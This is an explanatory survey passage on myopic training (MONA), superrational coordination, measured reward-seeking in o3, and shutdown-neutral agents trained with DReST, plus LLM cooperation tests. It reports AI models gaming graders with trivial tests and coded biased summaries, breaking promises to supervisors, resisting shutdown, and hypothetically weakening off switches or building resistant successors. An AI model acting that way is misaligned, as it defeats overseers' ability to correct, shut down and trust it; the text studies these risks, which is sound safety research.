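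Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state and current rewards but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The proof uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which an agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action can influence that variable and the variable can influence the reward the agent maximises.

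An ordinary agent could gain from disabling its off switch because it would go on to collect more rewards. A MONA agent would gain only if disabling the switch raised its immediate reward or the overseer's approval. It still gains by misleading the overseer about its current step, so the method depends on the overseer judging single steps well. None of the MONA experiments involved shutdown.

### What the MONA experiments found

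Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and another for code that passed the tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a sorted list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

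The other task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances pointed to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

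The MONA agents came close to 0.4. The ordinary agents exceeded it without mentioning nationality, by describing the same finances in more doubtful terms when the applicant was English. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and the MONA agents' scores hardly moved. A monitor's penalty for any mention of nationality doesn't seem to be why the ordinary agents hid it, because they still used the coded language in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions.

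The last experiment used a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box in the hole, so the agent was meant to push in only one. But the agent could also block the camera with one box and then push both in. The one-step MONA agent didn't learn to block the camera, while agents that looked further ahead did. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even then, at some horizons it could do the task without learning to block the camera.

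The agent cheated again when approval was based on results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer had a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scored the first step by the outcome. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy's decision. An overseer who approves whatever raised profits in the past would similarly restore the buyer's incentives that MONA is meant to remove.

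Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether a short horizon prevents collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. Agents with ordinary training could have learned to take turns winning at very low prices. They tried various ways of doing this, including hiding information in the digits of their bids, but in the end both bid up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The result is inconclusive because the ordinary agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

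### Goals that outgrow the episode

Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee an agent with short-term goals. The post *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only what happens within the episode, from myopic cognition, in which the agent cares only about the episode.

*Non-myopia stories*, a collection of ways in which an agent rewarded only within each episode could still come to care about later ones, gives the example of an AI that collects stamps and receives a reward each night for that day's stamps. "Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", and both earn the same reward in training. If training favours simple goals, the AI may end up caring about every future day. A language model could also acquire long-term goals by imitating people who have them, for example when a user asks how a particular business leader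 would run a company.

Developers might select for long horizons without meaning to. Suppose they train 100 collectors on daily rewards and, every 50 days, replace the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The daily rewards favour stamps collected that day, but the replacement favours collectors that give up a few stamps early to get more later. According to *Non-myopia stories*, Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection sometimes produces non-myopic behaviour, and that such behaviour also appeared in a standard learning method without this selection. An operator that keeps whichever buyer earned the most over a year also selects for long horizons, though more weakly if it compares only a few buyers.

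The way an overseer scores an agent's work can have a similar effect. Suppose a programmer rates each feature an agent builds by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent can score well by predicting user growth and planning for it, so it may learn to aim for growth over several years even though each episode lasts an hour. *Non-myopia stories* credits this argument to Richard Ngo. The argument applies directly to MONA, because MONA relies on an overseer's forecasts.

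A MONA agent that only wants approval would still avoid plans the overseer dislikes, but one that has come to want growth for its own sake might pursue growth in ways the overseer would reject. Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the reward for multi-step cheating may not stop an agent from cheating, since it may have picked up other aims elsewhere in its training.

Finally, training might lengthen an agent's horizon because a longer horizon can help an agent with a bad goal score better. Suppose an agent wants to collect only blue stamps but knows that its training rewards collecting every colour. If it cares only about today, it collects blue stamps and scores poorly. If it cares about all future days, it collects every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can collect blue stamps later. A longer horizon would raise its score, and could be an easier change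 for training to make than correcting its goal.

### The button and the next episode

An agent that cares only about its own episode may still act for the benefit of later episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses as its main example an agent that can press a button to gain 1 point, which makes the agent in the next episode lose 10. A myopic agent should press the button. An agent that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent does when it behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals after release.

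If every agent presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9 points. If they all refrain, each gets 0. The agent in episode 8 can't change what the agent in episode 7 did, but if the two are nearly identical and face the same choice, its own decision is evidence of what the other decided. This reasoning is called superrationality.

Let *p* be how much an agent's own choice changes its estimate of the chance that the previous agent refrained. If it would estimate 90 per cent after refraining and 20 per cent after pressing, *p* is 0.7. Refraining loses the agent 1 point but is associated with an expected gain of 10*p* points, so a superrational agent refrains whenever *p* is above 0.1. An agent that counts only what its action causes will press, however similar the other agents are.

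An agent's uncertainty about which episode it is in can have the same effect. Suppose pressing still gains 1 point but takes 10 from every agent after episode 1,000, including the agent that pressed, if it is one of them. If the agent believes there is a probability *q* that it is past episode 1,000, it expects 1 − 10*q* points from pressing, so it refrains if *q* is above 10 per cent. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might reason similarly.

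Uncertainty about identity can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers a prisoner's dilemma in which there is an even chance that the two players' moves get swapped. With the buyer's and supplier's payoffs, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 5 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 2.5 on average and defecting brings 1. Each player should therefore cooperate, whatever the other does.

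Superrationality could restore both cooperation and resistance to shutdown. Suppose a new buyer runs each day under the same account and places one order, and suppliers use grim trigger against the account. If the buyer inherits a clean record, it gets 3 points by being honest and 5 by cheating. Otherwise, it gets 1 point either way. Honesty is the better disposition if it makes a clean record at least twice as likely. But the buyer must stick to the policy it would have chosen before reading the record, because once it has seen a clean record, it gains 2 points by cheating.

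Now suppose today's buyer can give up 1 point to weaken the operator's switch, which saves tomorrow's buyer 10 points by preventing an interruption. The numbers are the same as for the button, so a superrational buyer would weaken the switch if *p* is above 0.1. A series of short-lived buyers could protect one another from shutdown even if none of them cared about tomorrow.

Training works against such coordination. The previous agent's choice is already fixed when an episode starts, so pressing always earns 1 point more than refraining in that episode, and reinforcement learning strengthens pressing. *Non-myopia stories* notes two exceptions: a model that is no longer in training, and coordination that itself raises the training reward. The daily buyers' resistance could fall under the first exception if they stop learning once their operator deploys them.

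*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests designing agents that always defect against copies of themselves, never wonder which episode they are in and never change themselves into another kind of agent. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would meet most of these requirements, but it would have a reason to change itself, since agents that coordinate often earn more. The design would also remove any cooperation that depends on superrationality, so developers would again lose some cooperation in exchange for less resistance.

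### What reinforcement learning makes models seek

Reinforcement learning may already be producing a kind of myopia unintentionally. A reward-seeker is a model that acts on its beliefs about what the process that scores its output (its grader) will reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, and warns that similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

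Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents written to look like ordinary text. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

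The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Each rate comes from about 300 trials. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

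Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training. But reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

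The variety of the training tasks may explain part of the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because the strategy of producing whatever the grader rewards applies to every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test arguments like this one.

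These results don't show how far ahead reward-seekers look. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or so that training doesn't change its other goals and it can gain influence later. A model that wants only approval for the current episode would lose nothing if it were shut down after grading, but a model protecting other goals might lose a great deal. Both behave the same way in the promise test. A version of the button could help distinguish them by offering a higher score now if the model gives up something it might want after the episode.

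The promise test also suggests that a reward-seeking buyer would keep its promises to suppliers when it expected the grader to reward honesty, but might break them when it expected the grader to consider only the price.

### What a short horizon costs

Myopic agents may miss good plans whose benefits take a long time to appear. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's forecasts are ideal. If the forecasts are based on predicting how an expert would continue, the agent does at least as well as the expert, but it loses the value of good plans that the overseer can't recognise.

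For this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They thought it would be useful where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

A myopic agent also has no stake in its reputation after the episode. If the buyer cares only about today and everyone knows it will place 20 orders, the last order is a known last round. The argument against cooperation in games of known length then applies to the whole day, although a buyer trained to reciprocate might still behave well. With MONA, the overseer can approve honest dealing to protect the company's name, but the buyer's good behavior then depends on the overseer continuing to notice and care.

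An operator could restore the buyer's own incentive to cooperate by ending each episode at random, with a 5 per cent chance after each order. The 0.95 probability of continuing is far above the 0.5 that grim trigger requires. But the buyer can then expect 19 more orders at any time, worth 57 points if it doesn't discount within the episode, and would give up as many as 57 points to prevent a certain shutdown. The trade-off therefore remains within each episode even if the agent's goals are limited to that episode. In the maths test, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 often resisted being shut down before they had finished, although they had no lasting memory to protect.

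Shorter episodes reduce this problem. If each episode is a single order, the operator waits at most one order for a moment when the buyer has nothing to lose. But the supplier can no longer influence that buyer by threatening to punish it on later orders.

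## Patient agents that are neutral about when they stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that would still care about later payoffs, unlike one trained to be myopic, but would have no preference about how long it runs.

Thornley calls the course of events from an agent's start to its shutdown a trajectory. His central condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies POST can prefer whichever of two equally long trajectories serves its goal better, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one looks. For example, a buyer that satisfies POST would prefer earning 30 points in ten orders to earning 20 in ten, but would have no preference between earning 30 points in ten orders and 1,000 in twenty.

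"Preference" refers only to behaviour here. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

You are probably indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, because one more dollar in either would make you prefer it. A preferential gap is a lack of preference that remains after some improvements to one of the options. In Thornley's example, you might have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown at certain salaries, and still have none if the clown's salary rose by a dollar a year. A large enough raise might give you a preference, but no improvement would give a POST agent a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

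The theorem about patient agents assumes Completeness, which rules out gaps. POST gives up Completeness but allows the agent to remain patient. The buyer in the earlier example still prefers 2 points today and 5 tomorrow to 3 on both days. But it has a gap between either of these and earning 3 today and then shutting down, so improving the two-day option no longer makes it willing to give up a point today to keep running.

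### Why the agent would leave the switch alone

Thornley responds to the concern that an agent with no preference about when it stops might choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. He argues that real actions rarely fix how long an agent will run. They only change the odds, and a competent agent never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. Allowing and resisting are therefore gambles over the same set of possible lengths. In his example, the agent wants only to make paperclips, and resisting shutdown leaves it with one fewer clip.

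| | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 clip (90% likely) | 3 clips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 clips (10% likely) | 2 clips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total number of clips resists being stopped early. Resisting leaves it with one clip fewer whether it stops early or late, and the only advantage is that a late stop becomes more likely. An agent with no preference between early and late stops therefore has no reason to resist.

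The argument assumes that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give up anything to change their odds. Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel picks your flavour: if you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. From this assumption and an extension of POST to gambles, he proves Neutrality, roughly that the agent never gives up anything to make one length more likely than another. Under Neutrality, the buyer that would have given up as many as 27 points to avoid a permanent shutdown would give up none.

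Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting uses resources it could put towards its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always the case, since resisting takes time and computing power. He describes an exception in which the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button. The agent would build there, although it wouldn't have interfered with a button elsewhere. Such accidents would be unlikely to prevent shutdown if there were several independent off switches.

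In another exception, the agent treats surviving after resisting as a sign that it is powerful, and so expects to make 10 clips in that case instead of 2. Neutrality then no longer determines whether it resists. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of power.

### Rewarding variety in length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same situation many times, in a series of "mini-episodes", and earns less for a length that it has already chosen often. In the *i*-th mini-episode, the reward for collecting a coin is

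λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a mini-episode of the length it chose. *k* is the number of available lengths, and *n* is the number of earlier mini-episodes that had the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent had spread its choices evenly, each length would have come up (*i* − 1)/*k* times by now. The formula therefore lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than that and raises it for a length chosen less often.

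Suppose there are two lengths (short and long), λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can in the time it has. The table shows its reward in each of four mini-episodes.

| Lengths chosen | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short every time | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Short, short, long, long | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 4.11 |

An agent that knew which lengths it had already chosen could balance them deliberately. During training, the agent doesn't have this information and every mini-episode looks the same, so it can't follow a schedule. The best it can do is choose each length with probability 1/2, which earns 4.01 points on average over four mini-episodes. The advantage over always choosing the same length grows with the number of mini-episodes. Over 64 of them, choosing at random earns about 67 points, compared with about 19 for always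 choosing the same length.

Whichever length a run has, the agent still gets the most reward by collecting as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses the two lengths equally often and does as well as possible at each.

### From gridworlds to language models

Thornley and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that move around a small grid and collect coins. In their main example, a run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly every time and collect a coin worth 3. Ten DReST agents pressed it about half the time. They collected the same coin when they pressed it and a coin worth 2 when they didn't.

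The researchers scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split. The DReST agents scored 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. Usefulness was the share of the available coin value an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. The DReST agents scored 0.90 and the ordinary agents 0.94. Both learned at about the same speed.

Designers of a more advanced agent may not know *m*, the most it could achieve in a given time. Thornley and colleagues therefore left *m* out in another test and made one length more rewarding than the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 even when the best coin at one length was worth ten times the best coin at the other. An agent that scores 0.5 still chooses the less common length about 11 per cent of the time.

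Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen in training. With two standard learning algorithms, the DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and the ordinary agents scored 0. For usefulness on the new grids, the DReST agents scored 0.74, and the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting their training grids too closely.

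They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and offered it a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer to let it run longer. With ordinary training it chose to influence the overseer in 91 per cent of 100 prompts, and with DReST in 47 per cent. But random answers would give about 50 per cent, so the model may only have learned to answer at random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this doubt with larger models and a better test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about tasks that could run for shorter or longer. They then tested the models on 500 prompts of a new kind, in which the model could accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. The speech will score 4 if the shutdown is early and 9 if it is late, and the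 chance of an early shutdown is 60 per cent. The model can cut that chance to 30 per cent, but the effort lowers both scores by a point. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an ordinary maximiser would make the effort and a neutral agent would not.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
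| Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Both models ended with a probability of paying well below one half, so random answering can't explain these results. But the probability was still substantial, whereas a neutral agent would never pay. If a model had ten independent chances to pay and took each with a probability of 30 per cent, it would pay at least once 97 per cent of the time. A model that always gave its most likely answer would pay much less often.

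The researchers also tested cases where influencing shutdown improved the score at both lengths, so a neutral agent should do it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama tended to avoid it. Llama may therefore have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general, which could be safe but is not neutrality. All of these choices were hypothetical, with no real task to finish or switch to disable.

### Would a neutral buyer keep its bargains?

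None of these experiments used a repeated game, so we have to infer from the theory whether a neutral agent would cooperate. Suppose the supplier uses grim trigger, and the operator may shut the buyer down after any order, no matter how the buyer behaves. The table compares a buyer that is always honest with one that cheats on its first order.

| Orders before shutdown | Honest buyer's total | Cheating buyer's total |
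|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 60 | 24 |

Cheating is better in a run of one order and worse in any run of three or more, so Neutrality alone doesn't determine which the agent chooses. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, from Neutrality and some further assumptions. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ maximises its expected payoff as if it could not affect how likely each run length is. Developers choose in training how much weight the agent gives to each length. If the weights match a constant 5 per cent risk of shutdown after each order, honesty is worth 60 points and cheating 24, so the buyer cooperates.

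Thornley's own example of patience supports this. An agent can earn one dollar now or wait and earn three dollars at the next step, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down in between. Under Neutrality+, the agent waits for the three dollars.

Neutrality+ might help with a known last round. The agent ignores the actual odds of each length. Unless training had also taught it to adjust, a buyer that learns its next order is almost certainly its last would still give later orders the weight it learned in training, so it would have the same reason to be honest as before. But it might also waste money on investments that almost certainly won't have time to pay off.

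The threat of shutdown, by contrast, should not deter a neutral buyer from cheating. Suppose the operator promises to switch off any buyer that cheats, and the suppliers never find out who cheated them. Cheating then brings 2 extra points in a run of any length, and its only drawback is that the run will probably be short. A neutral buyer doesn't care how long the run is, so it cheats. The same threat would give an ordinary patient buyer an extra reason to be honest.

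This inference about repeated games agrees with a case that Thornley discusses. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns an extra dollar whether or not the shutdown comes early. The user's expected gain falls from about $100 to $3.

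Punishments still work if the agent suffers them while it is running. A supplier can ship rejects or refuse to trade, and an operator can impose a fine. Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop trading with agents that resist shutdown. He also defines shutdown narrowly, as receiving a particular signal, so a neutral agent still avoids other kinds of harm. His rubbish-collecting robot waits for a gap in the traffic because a wrecked robot collects nothing for the rest of its run. By the same reasoning, a supplier could influence a buyer by threatening to crash the buyer's server, but not by threatening to have the operator switch the buyer off.

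In response to the stealing case, Thornley says people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. If stealing then counts as $0 rather than $2, the agent works instead of stealing. Similarly, if suppliers can't punish a neutral buyer for dishonesty, its honesty towards them would have to come from its goals.

### Thorstad on lost performance

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores that it could bring about a longer and better run.

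In Thorstad's gridworld example, pressing a button extends the run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses it, but a DReST agent does so only about half the time, however much more it could collect in the extra steps. The value it gives up therefore has no upper limit. The usefulness score doesn't include this loss, because each result is compared only with the best possible result for the run length the agent chose.

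Part of this objection applies more to training than to use. The agent chooses at random when each option makes the length of its run certain, and Thornley expects such choices to arise only in training. In use, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would plan ahead and invest, but it would not give up 1 point to extend its run and earn another 100. An operator who wants those points can extend the run instead, but must notice the opportunity.

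The stealing case is harder to answer, because there the agent's indifference to being switched off makes it behave badly. Thorstad's tax-dodger has the same fault, since the threat of jail doesn't deter him. Neutrality therefore worsens performance largely by removing deterrence. Thorstad accepts that safety can be worth a loss of performance, but he thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is too incomplete to show that this loss is worth accepting.

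### Successors that resist

A neutral agent could create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a new agent is to copy the old one, and the copies would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original agent would probably have to set up a training process, which overseers could watch for. It would also face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants.

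This reply is weaker for agents built on language models, which can hand work to another company's model without training anything. A neutral agent wouldn't pay extra for a model because it resists shutdown. But if the cheapest model happened to resist, neutrality would give the agent no reason to pick another.

In one kind of case, a neutral agent would deliberately build a successor that resists shutdown. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether its last step of work could earn $3 or nothing. It can build a robot now that will prevent the agent's shutdown only if the step could earn $3. A larger share of the agent's long runs will then be profitable. In Thornley's example, the average earnings of a long run rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, while those of a short run stay at $2. Neutrality therefore favours building the robot.

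But if the robot costs a dollar, the averages fall to about $2.33 and $1, and Neutrality+ favours not building it. Thornley therefore recommends making such commitments expensive. He adds that a neutral agent would build the robot as cheaply as possible, which would probably be too obvious for overseers to miss.

### Would training instil these preferences in capable models?

Thornley thinks POST should be easier to instil than a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Overseers can easily observe how long a run lasted, so they will rarely reward the wrong behaviour. Resistance to shutdown can be harder to judge, because an agent might avoid an early end either by satisfying its user or by manipulating him. POST is also a simple condition, so it may carry over better to new situations. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making POST robust might prove as hard as fully aligning the agent,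 and they plan to compare POST with other conditions.

A capable model might also choose lengths at random only because it believes its grader rewards that, and it could then behave differently once it no longer expected to be graded. The reward-seeking versions of o3 similarly kept or broke promises depending on what they believed about their grader.

Even an agent that acquired these preferences might have a reason to change them. Suppose a buyer is due to earn 2 points today and 5 tomorrow. It has no preference between this and earning 3 today and then shutting down, so it might accept a swap. It might then swap again, for 3 points on both days, and end up worse off than it started. An agent could protect itself from such losses by forming preferences where it had none, but that would give it a stake in survival again. Thornley replies that it could instead stick to a plan, such as refusing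 any swap that leaves it worse off than an option it has already given up.

To follow that rule, the buyer has to remember its earlier swaps, but DReST works only if the agent can't remember which lengths it chose before. Developers would have to train a persistent buyer without its ledger and restore the ledger afterwards. The language models in these tests answered separate prompts with no record of earlier ones, so the results don't show whether an agent would stay neutral after accumulating a year of notes.

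## Cooperation that does not need a long-lived agent

An agent that is myopic, or neutral about shutdown, has less reason to resist being switched off, but some threats that keep a patient agent honest do not work on it. In the extreme case, suppose a company starts a fresh buyer for every order. The buyer has no record of earlier orders and no interest in later ones, so it gains 2 points by cheating a cooperative supplier and loses nothing afterwards. The company could hope that the model is disposed to cooperate, change the terms of the trade so that honesty is the buyer's better choice within a single order, or hold someone who will still be around later responsible for what the buyer does.

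### Comparing the arrangements

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, compared several such arrangements in games between language models. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told the models to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

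The models played each game once with no further rules, and then under five arrangements:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Basic reputation: partners change at random every round, and players see what their current partner did recently.
- Extended reputation: players also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, and those partners' partners.
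- Mediation: players can hand their move to a third party that follows a published rule.
- Contracts: players can agree to pay each other amounts that depend on their moves.

The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players get when everyone defects and 1 is what they get when everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
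|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The score equals the share of cooperative moves in the first two games, but in the trust game it measures only how often the first player invested. A second player who keeps all the returns gains exactly what the first player loses, so the average doesn't change. The 0.67 for basic reputation is therefore not evidence that the second players were trustworthy.

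When the models played only once, all of them except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually reciprocated cooperation in Affonso's repeated games, but in a single game it had no earlier move to respond to. A company that starts a new buyer agent for each order therefore can't count on the agent to reciprocate, at least unless the company shows it how the supplier has behaved before.

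### Mediators and contracts

A good mediator for the buyer and the supplier would cooperate on behalf of both if both delegate their moves to it, and defect on behalf of either one that delegates alone. If the supplier delegates, the buyer gets 3 points by delegating too, 1 by staying out and cheating, and 0 by staying out and paying in full. If the supplier stays out, delegating gets the buyer the same result as defecting, which is its best reply anyway. The buyer therefore never does worse by delegating, even if it will never trade again. The rule for lone delegators is essential because if the mediator cooperated on their behalf, the buyer could stay out, cheat and collect 5 points when the supplier delegates.

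A contract changes the players' payoffs but leaves them free to choose their moves. Suppose both sign an agreement that anyone who cheats pays the other 3 points. Cheating a cooperative supplier now earns the buyer 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 it gets by paying in full. If the supplier cheats, the buyer gets 3 points in compensation if it paid, but only 1 point if it also cheated, because the two fines cancel out. The buyer therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the supplier does. Any fine above 2 points has this effect, and if both cooperate, neither has to pay it.

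Both arrangements work at a discount factor of zero, because they change the payoffs of the current round. But a buyer that cares only about today's order will ignore a fine that arrives next month. The supplier could instead ask for a deposit of 3 points before the order and return it once the payment clears, as long as it does so before the buyer's episode ends. A deposit should also work on an agent that is neutral about shutdown, since an agent that doesn't pay loses the deposit however long the run is.

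Tewolde and colleagues had the models design the mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one, all players voted for any they approved of, and the game went ahead with a winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the other players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figure was 81 per cent. Voting made up for many of the bad proposals because a group often needed only one good one.

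Weaker models had more trouble with mediators. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Contracts carry a different risk, because a player can sign away its own earnings. In the public goods game with contracts available, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone free-rides, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets when everyone contributes. These averages varied widely between runs, but a supplier still has reason to worry that its agent might sign a bad contract.

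The models' written explanations for cooperating mostly mentioned their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do. If these explanations are accurate, the models would probably defect again once nobody enforced the contract. The experiment's software enforced every contract, but real traders need a court, a deposit or a payment system that neither side can override.

### Selection and the length of the future

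Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a market in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The simulation started all six configurations with equal shares and ran for 1,000 steps. When the models played each game once, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, and to 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. In these three cases, most of the original shortfall came from models that users would abandon. The researchers couldn't run this test for reputation because its results came from changing groups rather than fixed pairings.

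In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, selection eliminated a cooperative model when matches were very short. A mediator or contract can make cooperation profitable even in a match of one round, so competition between operators does not have to favour cheats when agents are short-lived. But the simulation was limited to six existing models, whereas in a real market somebody could build an agent to exploit badly written contracts.

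The researchers varied the continuation probability only in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores hardly depended on it under repetition, but under reputation they tended to be higher when the probability was lower.

| Continuation probability | Repetition | Basic reputation | Extended reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

With these payoffs, grim trigger requires a continuation probability of at least 0.5, and the stricter risk-dominance test requires about 0.67. An agent that calculated correctly could therefore cooperate in all three rows, so the flat result for repetition does not show that the models ignored the future. Testing a probability of 0.3, which is below both thresholds, would have been more informative. The results for basic reputation are harder to explain, because a longer future should make a good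 record more valuable.

### Why reputation sometimes fails

Tewolde and colleagues proved that extended reputation can support full cooperation if the continuation probability is high enough. The models did defect 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Timing may explain part of this, because only first-round players have no history, and at that point nobody has defected yet. Still, a player gains little from cooperating if its next partner is likely to defect anyway.

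The models did better in a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Basic reputation raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.96 out of 5. Their difficulty with reputation seems to arise when a partner can gain by cheating.

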